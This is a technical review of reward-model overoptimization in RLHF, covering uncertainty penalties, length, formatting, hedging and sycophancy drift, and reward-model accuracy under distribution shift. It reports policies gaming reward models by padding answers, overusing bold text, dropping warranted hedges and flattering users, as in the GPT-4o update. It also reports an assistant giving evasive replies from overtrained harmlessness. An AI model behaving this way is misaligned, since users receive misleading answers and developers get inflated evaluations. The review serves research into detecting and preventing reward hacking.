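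In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample several responses to each prompt from the supervised model before reinforcement learning and average their rewards. During PPO, they subtract that average from the reward of each new response. The average is fixed in advance, so it depends only on the prompt and should cancel, but they report gains from subtracting it. On the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, their policy won 32.4% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and human annotators decided the unclear cases.

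Part of their theoretical explanation is that the subtraction penalizes uncertain prompts. In a simplified model where every reward is 0 or 1, the expected contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c0 − c1, where c0 and c1 are the reward model's rates of false ones and false zeros on the prompt. But the ordinary reward already contains that factor, because a truly good response earns 1 − c1 on average and a truly bad one earns c0, so they differ by 1 − c0 − c1 before any subtraction.

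Shen and colleagues also mention lower variance, which fits the cancellation result better. Their reward scaling may contribute too. They divide rewards by a running standard deviation, and removing each prompt's average probably reduces that deviation, which would make the scaled rewards larger relative to the KL penalty. Their main comparison does not separate these causes.

### Penalties that can reorder responses

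A score u(x,y) that depends on the response can change which answer ranks highest. Suppose the uncertainties of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 1.5, which average to the earlier prompt-only score of 0.8. With λ = 1, the penalized rewards are 0.5, 1.1 and 0.7, so best-of-n now picks B instead of C. At β = 0.5, B's probability under the optimal policy rises from 0.23 to 0.56 and C's falls from 0.63 to 0.17. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether C's uncertainty signals an error.

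The choice of λ = 1 has some theoretical support. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the single reward for each prompt and response with a probability distribution over possible rewards. They then let an adversary shift that distribution towards low values, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original. The worst-case reward is −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. If the original distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β), so at β = 0.5 the variance is subtracted with a coefficient of 1.

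Three common rules for combining an ensemble of reward models follow from this formula. It approaches the ensemble's mean as β grows and its lowest score as β shrinks to zero. The third rule, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, is exact when the scores are normally distributed but can go wrong otherwise. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 2 and two score it at 0. At β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 0.77 and the variance rule gives 0.89. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the variance rule gives −1.96, far below the ensemble's lowest score. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also noisy. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at about 71% for five models.

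If the reward has the same spread around its mean for every response to a prompt, the worst-case reward falls by the same amount for all of them. The correction then depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared. It affects the comparison only if the uncertainty varies between responses to the same prompt.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates for reward models, surveys how earlier work uses those estimates. The last column of the table follows from the cancellation result.

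| Use of the uncertainty | What the developer does | Effect if the uncertainty depends only on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtracts it from the reward | None on the optimal policy |
| Worst-case objective | Optimizes the lowest plausible reward | None if the reduction is equal for all responses to a prompt |
| Pessimistic best-of-n | Picks the response with the best penalized score | None |
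| Exploration bonus | Adds it to the reward to encourage new responses | None on the optimal policy |
| Filter | Discards uncertain samples | Removes all responses to a prompt or none |
| Weight on preference data | Gives some comparisons more influence on the reward model | Shifts the reward model's effort between prompts |
| Active labeling | Collects comparisons where uncertainty is high | Chooses prompts, but not which responses to compare |

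A prompt-level score can also affect the choice of response when it is an input to the reward model. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes a method called UALIGN, which gives the reward model the policy's semantic entropy, a measure of how much its sampled answers to one question vary in meaning. The reward model could then learn, for example, to prefer a hedged answer when the entropy is high and a direct one when it is low. Because the score's effect now depends on the response, it doesn't cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared. However, the reward model has to learn this dependence from preference data, so it is as open to error as the rest of the reward.

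Some terms look prompt-only but still have an effect. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy against the worst reward function in a confidence region around the learned one. Its objective subtracts the average reward of a set of reference responses, much as Shen and colleagues' does. With a fixed reward function, that term would cancel. But the adversary chooses the reward function after comparing the policy's responses with the reference responses, so the reference term changes which function it chooses and therefore the rewards of individual responses.

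## How optimized responses change in length, format, tone and hedging

To detect policy drift, a score must measure something in the response that changes. Researchers have used fixed sets of prompts to measure how reinforcement learning changes the length and formatting of answers, how confident they sound and how readily they agree with the user. These changes usually come from a reward model that overrates some feature, but one well-documented kind of lengthening comes from the training algorithm and occurs without any reward model.

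### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies with PPO on three preference datasets, using a separate reward model for each. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both the good and the bad reply. The researchers compared answers to held-out prompts before and after reinforcement learning.

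| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

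The third row comes from sorting the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after training within each bucket. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only about 0.02 within buckets. Nearly all of the gain came from answers getting longer, because the reward model already scored longer answers higher.

That estimate is shaky for WebGPT because the old and new answers barely overlap in length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with three times the KL coefficient, which keeps the new answers closer to the old ones. The share that length could not explain was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to get longer.

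The length-only reward uses no reward model. It is 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|, which peaks when the answer is L tokens long (156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD). Policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on a learned reward. The judge was a simulated panel of 12 prompted language models, which may favour long answers. Length can't have been the panel's only criterion, though, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of 8 samples was longer than the length-only policy's answers but won less often. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out padding and repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding description.

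Their evidence points to the reward model as the main cause. The preference data favour longer responses only slightly. Always choosing the longer response agrees with the label 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models favour length much more strongly, with average correlations between length and reward of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively among eight answers to the same prompt. During training, the reward models' predictions were uncertain for most pairs. Their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer response.

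Changes to PPO reduced the growth in length but did not stop it. Tripling the KL coefficient shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120 but also removed more than half of the reward gain. Changing the preference data had more varied effects. On Stack, Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. The correlation between length and reward fell to −0.09, and the new policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, yet won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The same balancing left the WebGPT reward model's accuracy close to chance, and on RLCD the correlation barely changed.

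Later work has tried to remove length bias more precisely. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, train a small network to predict reward from length alone, then retrain the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with that prediction. The fitted curve rises steeply for short answers, flattens for long ones, and in some cases dips slightly at the end. A fixed penalty per token therefore corrects too little for short answers and too much for long ones. The researchers tested the retrained reward model with best-of-8 and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop, but not with PPO. Answers became less verbose and won more often when the comparison was adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

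Some developers may now have overcorrected for length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers to grade-school mathematics questions. Each pair had a wrong answer of about 180 words and a right answer of either about 170 words or about 480. An older model performed at chance when the right answer was short but usually chose it when it was long, which shows that the model was rewarding length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the right answer was long.

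Fein and colleagues correct both faults by editing the embedding φ(x,y). They find a direction for verbosity by subtracting the mean embedding of the concise right answers from that of the verbose ones, then remove each response's component along it before the last layer computes the reward. On held-out prompts with 64 candidate answers each, the mean absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. They didn't train any policies, but if the over-correction carries over to training, a policy optimized against one of the newer reward models could drift towards short answers, and a monitor that only looks for growth in length would miss it.

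### Length growth from the training algorithm

GRPO normally averages its loss over the tokens of each response. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 400. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.0025. The update penalizes each token of the long answer a quarter as much, so wrong answers tend to get longer. For right answers, where the advantage is positive, the same averaging favours short ones.

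*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics questions. A program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward gains had slowed. When the researchers removed the division by length and by the group's standard deviation, the runaway growth did not occur, and wrong answers on test questions were much shorter. Length still rose with reward in both versions, so the division by length explains only part of the growth.

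Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, found the same pattern on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Wrong answers first became shorter under GRPO and then grew substantially. When the researchers trained on right answers only, lengths stayed roughly level. The effect can be small early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), a base model's wrong answers to 100 grade-school problems rose from an average of 281 tokens to 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212.

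The same division occurs in RLHF code. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, although perhaps in a different version. The loss may therefore have added to the growth that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023, but it can't explain the correlation between length and reward among answers to one prompt, because they measured that on the reward model itself.

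In the mathematics runs, a novelty score based on length would rise throughout, even though the checker kept grading nearly every answer correctly. The drift is real, but a faulty reward did not cause it.

### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tracked formatting from the preference data through the reward model to the trained policy. In both human-labeled and GPT-4-labeled data, the preferred responses were longer and had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 also favored emoji and links, but people did not.

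To test preference models directly, the researchers took responses that contained a formatting feature and made otherwise identical copies without it. They made 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version half the time. The table shows five of the seven models tested.

| Preference model | Chooses bold | Chooses lists | Chooses emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
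| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |

All five reward models favour bold text but differ sharply on emoji, so the formatting a policy drifts towards depends on the reward model it trains against. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases. The retraining weakened the preference for bold and strengthened the one for lists.

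A win rate shows the direction of a bias but not its size, which determines how far the optimal policy moves. *SteerRM* (2026) defines the size as the reward of the Markdown version of an answer minus the reward of the plain version. Gaps of 0.1 and 1.5 could both produce a win rate of 95%, but at β = 0.5 the first multiplies the odds of the formatted answer by 1.2 and the second by 20.

Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 preference pairs that contained no formatted responses, and it chose bold 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added pairs in which a formatted response beat an otherwise identical plain one. Adding about 500 bold pairs, or 0.7% of the baseline, raised the rate for bold to 88%. In a separate run, the same share of list pairs raised the rate for lists to 77.5%. The responses in each added pair differ only in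 formatting, so the reward model can fit the label only by rewarding formatting, and nothing in the filtered data contradicts this. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) follows the same protocol and reports 89.0% for bold and 92.5% for lists. Zhang and colleagues give the same figures for one of their own reward models, so the two results may not be independent.

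The bias carried over to the policies. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used bold and lists often. After training, its answers to a fixed set of test questions contained more of both, whichever of four reward models had supplied the labels, including the one trained on the filtered data.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a model with milder formatting habits and compared offline DPO, which uses answers sampled once at the start, with PPO and iterative DPO, which samples new answers from the updated policy in each round. Offline and iterative DPO used the same amount of reward-model scoring. Both online methods ended with more bold and lists than offline DPO, and iterative DPO reached the offline level after a third of its prompts. Each new round samples from a policy that already formats more heavily, which gives the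 reward model more formatted answers to favour. Zhang and colleagues did not measure emoji after training, so the emoji column in the table describes only the preference models.

Deleting the formatted pairs from the preference data is a poor remedy. It removed the bias but also 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on chat comparisons fell from 98.3% to 92.2%.

### Hedging and confidence

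*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) separates phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", from those that weaken it, such as "it might be". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. If a plain answer and a weakened answer to the same question had these average scores, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time.

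In the human preference data behind such models, annotators also tended to reject weakeners, though they had no particular liking for strengtheners. Models that had been through RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while base and instruction-tuned models did the reverse. This compares kinds of model and does not follow one policy through a run, so other parts of post-training may have contributed. Plain statements outscored emphatic ones by more than three points, which suggests that a policy optimized against this reward model would mostly learn to stop hedging and would gain little by adding "I'm certain". That drift is slightly different from what is usually called overconfidence.

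Fein and colleagues still found the bias in the reward models they tested in 2026. On four question-answering benchmarks, they compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". By their standard, a reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer. All five models scored the unhedged wrong answer higher than the hedged one. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged. Removing a hedging direction from the embedding, in the same way as for verbosity, reduced the penalty in all five models.

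A vague answer can be cautious without admitting doubt, and reward models seem to favor vagueness. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite specific answers to research questions as broad, noncommittal ones. Reward models scored the vague versions higher far more often than people preferred them, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. A policy could therefore stop saying "I'm not sure" and become less specific in the same training run. Counting hedging phrases would detect only the first change.

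Optimization has pushed the other way on harmful prompts. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often evaded harmful requests because the crowdworkers who labeled its training data had rewarded evasion. The paper's new method replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgements. When over-trained, the policy told users that they were valued and cared for in its replies to most red-teaming prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful output. Both the evasion and these stock reassurances came from optimizing for harmlessness past the point where the replies were useful.

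Hedging can also raise the reward when a judge checks claims one by one. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to caption images and penalizes excess hedging to stop the model from systematically using it to game the judge. It counts hedging phrases, allows a number that grows with the length of the caption, and multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1) for each one beyond that, so five excess hedges cut the reward to 61% of its original value. The penalty shows that the developers expected this drift, although they chose its strength without tuning.

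Whether a policy hedges more or less depends on the prompts and on what the judge penalizes. In a mixed pool of prompts, opposite changes can cancel out in the average. Suppose half the prompts are factual and half are harmful, and 20% of answers to each kind start out cautious. If training lowers the rate to 5% on factual prompts and raises it to 35% on harmful ones, the average is still 20%. The shifts show up only when the rate is measured separately for each kind of prompt.

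### Tone

Agreement with the user is harder to measure than bold text, because agreeing is often correct. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only questions that a reward model could answer without a suggested answer, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The reward models favoured the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. When the user's suggestion was right, they agreed with it 60% to nearly 100% of the time.

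The correction that had worked for length and hedging failed here. Removing an agreement direction from the embedding reduced agreement with both correct and incorrect suggestions. In these models, flattery and legitimate agreement seem to share much of the same representation, so a novelty score computed from that embedding may also distinguish them poorly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a broader kind of flattery on 100 questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They rewrote neutral answers to praise the question and endorse its premise. Language model judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' overall rate was close to the human one. A policy trained with language models as judges could therefore gain from flattery that people are indifferent to.

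On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. This behavior appeared in everyday conversations, without unusual prompts.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained what it thought had happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in small-scale tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI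 had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release checks and released the update.

This is a company's diagnosis of its own product, and outsiders cannot rerun the training with and without the new signal. Unlike the laboratory cases, though, it involves thumbs-up ratings from real users who apparently liked the answers at the time. The new signal may therefore have recorded their reactions accurately and still been a poor guide to what helped them.

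### Separating wanted from unwanted change

A drift towards lists is not in itself evidence of exploitation, because many people prefer longer and better organized answers, and RLHF is meant to teach a policy such preferences. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative. In a sample of the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

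One way to separate the two is to compare a reward model with people on matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result into a new plain version. Both versions have been through the rewriter, which helps cancel its side effects. For each feature, three people judge each of 100 pairs, and the majority decides. Skew is how often the reward model prefers the exaggerated version, and it should match the human rate, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree.

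Reward models disagreed with people on about 15% of pairs for structure and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. So people may want most of a drift towards lists, at least on prompts like these, but probably don't want a drift towards jargon. Reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but often on different questions. A reward model that matches people only on average can still teach the policy to flatter on questions where people don't prefer it.

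Annotators also reject hedged answers, so their votes are not always the right standard. Fein and colleagues therefore use questions with known answers, where a reward model is mistaken if it prefers a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one, even if annotators would agree with it. This method excludes most requests for advice or writing, which don't have checkable answers.

A third test uses real comparisons. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. In every pair, people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and used at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would score 100% on this set, so a high score means little without a test in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues test both directions by splitting their test data by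 whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. The longer one won in 58% of pairs. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would be right on all of those pairs and wrong on the rest, while one without length bias should be about equally accurate on both parts.

These tests measure whether a feature deserves a higher reward, but not how much of it the policy should produce, and optimization can turn a reasonable preference into an excessive one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 65.5% figure implies that a structured answer is worth 0.64 points more than an unstructured one. Suppose a reward model learns this gap and applies it to every prompt, and that 30% of the reference policy's answers are structured. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy structures 61% of its answers. At β = 0.1, it structures 99.6%, including answers to the many prompts where people would have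 chosen prose.

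## Whether reward models fail on new prompts or on new responses

Policies change the length, format and tone of their answers while the prompts stay the same, and reward models overrate some of these changes. This doesn't show whether a reward model loses more accuracy on new responses than on new prompts. Some researchers alter a trained reward model's test data by hand, which lets them change the prompts and the responses separately. Others train a policy against the reward model and track the result, which produces the response shift that matters in practice but usually leaves the prompts unchanged.

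### Tests on altered data

LeVine and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2023. They tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher reward to the summary people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. They then repeated the test on the translated data described earlier and averaged the results over the three languages.

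| Source texts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

On the English pairs, the reward model's accuracy is 22.3 points above chance. Translating the prompts lowers accuracy by 2.0 points, translating the responses lowers it by 6.6, and translating both lowers it by 7.9. New responses therefore reduce accuracy about three times as much as new prompts do.

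Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where it is 80% confident. Translating the prompts slightly improved calibration, but translating the responses made the model overconfident.

Part of the difference exists because the accuracy test compares two rewards for the same prompt, so an error that depends only on the prompt cancels, just as a prompt-only penalty does. A reward model that scored every summary of a French text five points too high would lose no accuracy, and the error would not change the optimal policy.

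New prompts may have little effect because the reward model makes little use of any prompt. Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced the prompts with random words, accuracy and confidence fell less than they expected, and they concluded that the model is relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. A reward model that barely uses the source text can still score fluent summaries above clumsy ones, but it cannot detect whether a fluent summary describes the right text. A policy could exploit that weakness even on familiar prompts.

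Translation produces only one size of shift, so the researchers also scrambled the text to varying degrees. They inserted a random word, deleted a word or replaced it with a random one, each with a set probability, and repeated each setting ten times. Accuracy fell as the probability rose, again faster for scrambled responses than for scrambled prompts. Under mild scrambling of the responses, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the model was often confident when it was wrong. Under heavy scrambling, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration was better than on clean text. Translation had about the same effect as a scrambling probability of 15%.

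Neither design reproduces policy drift. Translation changes both summaries in the same way and keeps their meaning, so the human preference should still hold, but a drifting policy changes what its answers contain. Scrambling makes text worse, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards text that the reward model scores highly. LeVine and colleagues say that scrambling represents no real-world shift and that the human preference may no longer hold when most words are random.

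That last difference probably matters most. A translator or a random-word generator has no access to the reward model, so it triggers the model's errors only by chance, and some of those errors lower the reward, whereas optimization pushes a policy toward errors that raise it. Tests on altered data may therefore understate the damage from an equally large shift caused by optimization. LeVine and colleagues also tested only one reward model on one task, and they left shifts in style and subject to later work, although much of the change during RLHF is in style.

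A later experiment comes a little closer. Lin and colleagues, who tested prompt shift and response shift separately, set out to compare two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is a separate network that outputs a score. The other kind comes free with DPO, because a policy π_dpo trained that way implies a reward:

r(x,y) = β · log( π_dpo(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π_ref is the policy before DPO. The formula gives a high reward to responses that DPO made more probable.

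In the response-shift test, two versions of LLaMA3-8B answered the same prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. One version was instruction-tuned, and developers had trained the other further with repeated rounds of DPO. Because of this preference optimization, the further-trained version's answers resemble those of a drifted policy more than translations do. But its developers had not optimized it against the reward models under test, so there is no particular reason to expect its answers to exploit those models' errors.

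The explicit reward model beat the implied one both on new prompts and on new responses. Broader tests on six preference datasets and three base models changed prompts and responses together. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on data like its training set and more than 90% on data from other sources. Across five combinations of training and test conditions, the implied model lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most.

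We cannot tell from these results whether prompt shift or response shift hurts reward models more. Human labelers judged summaries in the prompt-shift test, while GPT-4 judged chat answers in the response-shift test. The training data also differed. A larger drop in one test could reflect a harder task or a noisier judge.

Lin and colleagues also used the two kinds of reward model to train Gemma-2B, a small chat model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implied one. The reward model that generalizes better produced the better policy. But the later rounds used prompts from a different collection, so the gain could come from better handling of new prompts, new responses or both.

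### What training runs can and cannot show

In a training run, a simple identity settles part of the question in advance. Write e(x,y) for the proxy reward minus the gold reward, with both on the same scale. The average gap at step t is the mean of e(x,y) over the prompts and the policy's responses. If the prompt distribution is fixed, the change in the gap since the start is

E[ Σ_y ( π_t(y|x) − π0(y|x) ) · e(x,y) ], with x drawn from P(x)

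where π_t is the policy at step t. If no response probability has changed, the sum is zero. Any growth in the gap therefore comes from changed responses, whatever the reward model is like. An experiment on a fixed pool could not have found anything else.

An experiment can still show how large the gap gets, whether gold reward falls, and whether the reward model is less accurate on new responses than on old ones. The prompt also matters, because e(x,y) can be much larger for some prompts than for others.

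Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes with d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. They drew prompts from one broad collection of written instructions, in the same setting as InstructGPT, and both responses in each labeled pair answer the same prompt. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n. This holds for any fixed prompt distribution, whether or not individual prompts recur. Their curves therefore show how gold reward changes as responses shift, but not as prompts shift.

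They tried several formulas and settled on two. Both start at zero, because the researchers shift the scores so that the initial policy has a gold reward of zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. The a term describes the initial gain, and the b term bends the curve down.

For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The second distance is twice the first, so the policy loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The decline after the peak is therefore more gradual under reinforcement learning.

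Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then successfully used it to predict the gold reward up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Their reinforcement-learning formula implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, and they say it probably fails there.

The same rise and fall against KL divergence appears in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. The pattern therefore does not by itself show that a reward model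 is scoring unfamiliar responses.

KL divergence is also a poor measure of exploitation. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that affect neither proxy nor gold reward, which increases divergence without any exploitation. A small, targeted change can also alter behavior substantially. In their runs, reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward as best-of-n at a much higher divergence, and the two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward. A detector that tracks divergence would therefore respond differently to the two methods at the same level of exploitation.

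Penalizing divergence did not help in their experiments either. Runs with different KL penalties had about the same gold reward once they reached the same divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Policy size also mattered little. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so gold reward declined more slowly.

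#### Two explanations for the decline

A falling gold reward suggests that the reward model fails on responses unlike its training data, but Gao and colleagues infer this cause rather than measure it. They draw on a classification of the ways a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

In the simplest way, the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and optimization selects for both. If both parts are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward p is

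p · Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

With equal variances, a response that scores 3 on the proxy has an average gold reward of 1.5, so the proxy overstates quality even on familiar responses. But the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does. This mechanism can therefore explain a gap between the two curves, but not why gold reward turns downward.

The researchers explain the downturn by extremal Goodhart, in which the link between proxy and gold weakens outside the reward model's training data, as in the length bias described earlier. They expect this to be the main reason for the b term. The inference is reasonable, and it fits the smaller b of larger reward models, but the curves alone cannot confirm it because they don't show how familiar each response is to the reward model.

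#### Accuracy on supported and unsupported responses

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the cause in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model, used it to relabel 30,000 preference pairs, and trained smaller proxies on the new labels. They then optimized Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, against the proxies and kept all the responses it generated in the process.

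They used a language model fitted to the preference data to sort these responses into two groups. A response is supported if the preference data make every token in it possible at its position in the text, and unsupported otherwise. They paired each response with the initial model's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one.

They agreed on 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses, about the same as on ordinary test data, and on 58.1% of the pairs with unsupported ones. Chance agreement is 50%, so the proxy keeps less than a third of its advantage over guessing on the unsupported pairs. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. If that share rose from 20% to 80%, overall agreement would fall from 72.3% to 61.7% with no change to the proxy.

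This is stronger evidence than the fitted curves because it ties the reward model's errors to a measured property of the responses. Pairing each response with an answer to the same prompt also removes errors that depend only on the prompt. But the two groups of responses can still differ in other ways.

Response length can confound a comparison between answers with and without unsupported tokens. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported. Then about 10% of 100-token answers contain at least one unsupported token, and 33% of 400-token answers do. The unsupported group would therefore have a larger share of long answers. A reward model that overrates length could do badly on that group largely because its answers are longer.

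The two groups may also contain different mixes of prompts, even though the responses in each pair share a prompt. If unsupported tokens appear more often on prompts unlike any in the preference data, part of the 17.8-point difference comes from those prompts. Comparing supported and unsupported responses to the same prompts would remove this possibility.

Dai and colleagues assume that the prompts used in reinforcement learning resemble those used to train the reward model. They note that when a prompt is unfamiliar, there may be no response to it that resembles the reward model's training data. They leave the shift between the two sets of prompts to later research.

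### Updating the reward model for new responses

If the reward model fails because the responses have changed, updating it for the new responses should help even when the prompts stay the same. The usual way is to collect new human comparisons from the current policy and train again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

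k · (d/k) · ( a − b·log(d/k) ) = d · ( a − b·log d + b·log k )

The new reward models add b·d·log k to the gold reward. With a single reward model, the gold reward would peak at b·d, and four rounds would give 1 + log 4, or about 2.4, times as much at the same distance. The researchers did not test this prediction, and they note that it must fail when k is large because their formula does not hold for very short distances.

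#### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons instead of collecting new labels. They describe overoptimization as covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the correct answer for each input stays the same. If the policy starts writing one of two responses more often, people's preference between them stays the same. The shift does lasting harm when the reward model cannot match human preferences on every input.

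The standard remedy, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each old comparison by the ratio of response probabilities given earlier. If the current policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to generate each response in a pair, that pair's loss is multiplied by four. The prompt's probability cancels from the ratio only if both stages use the same prompt distribution.

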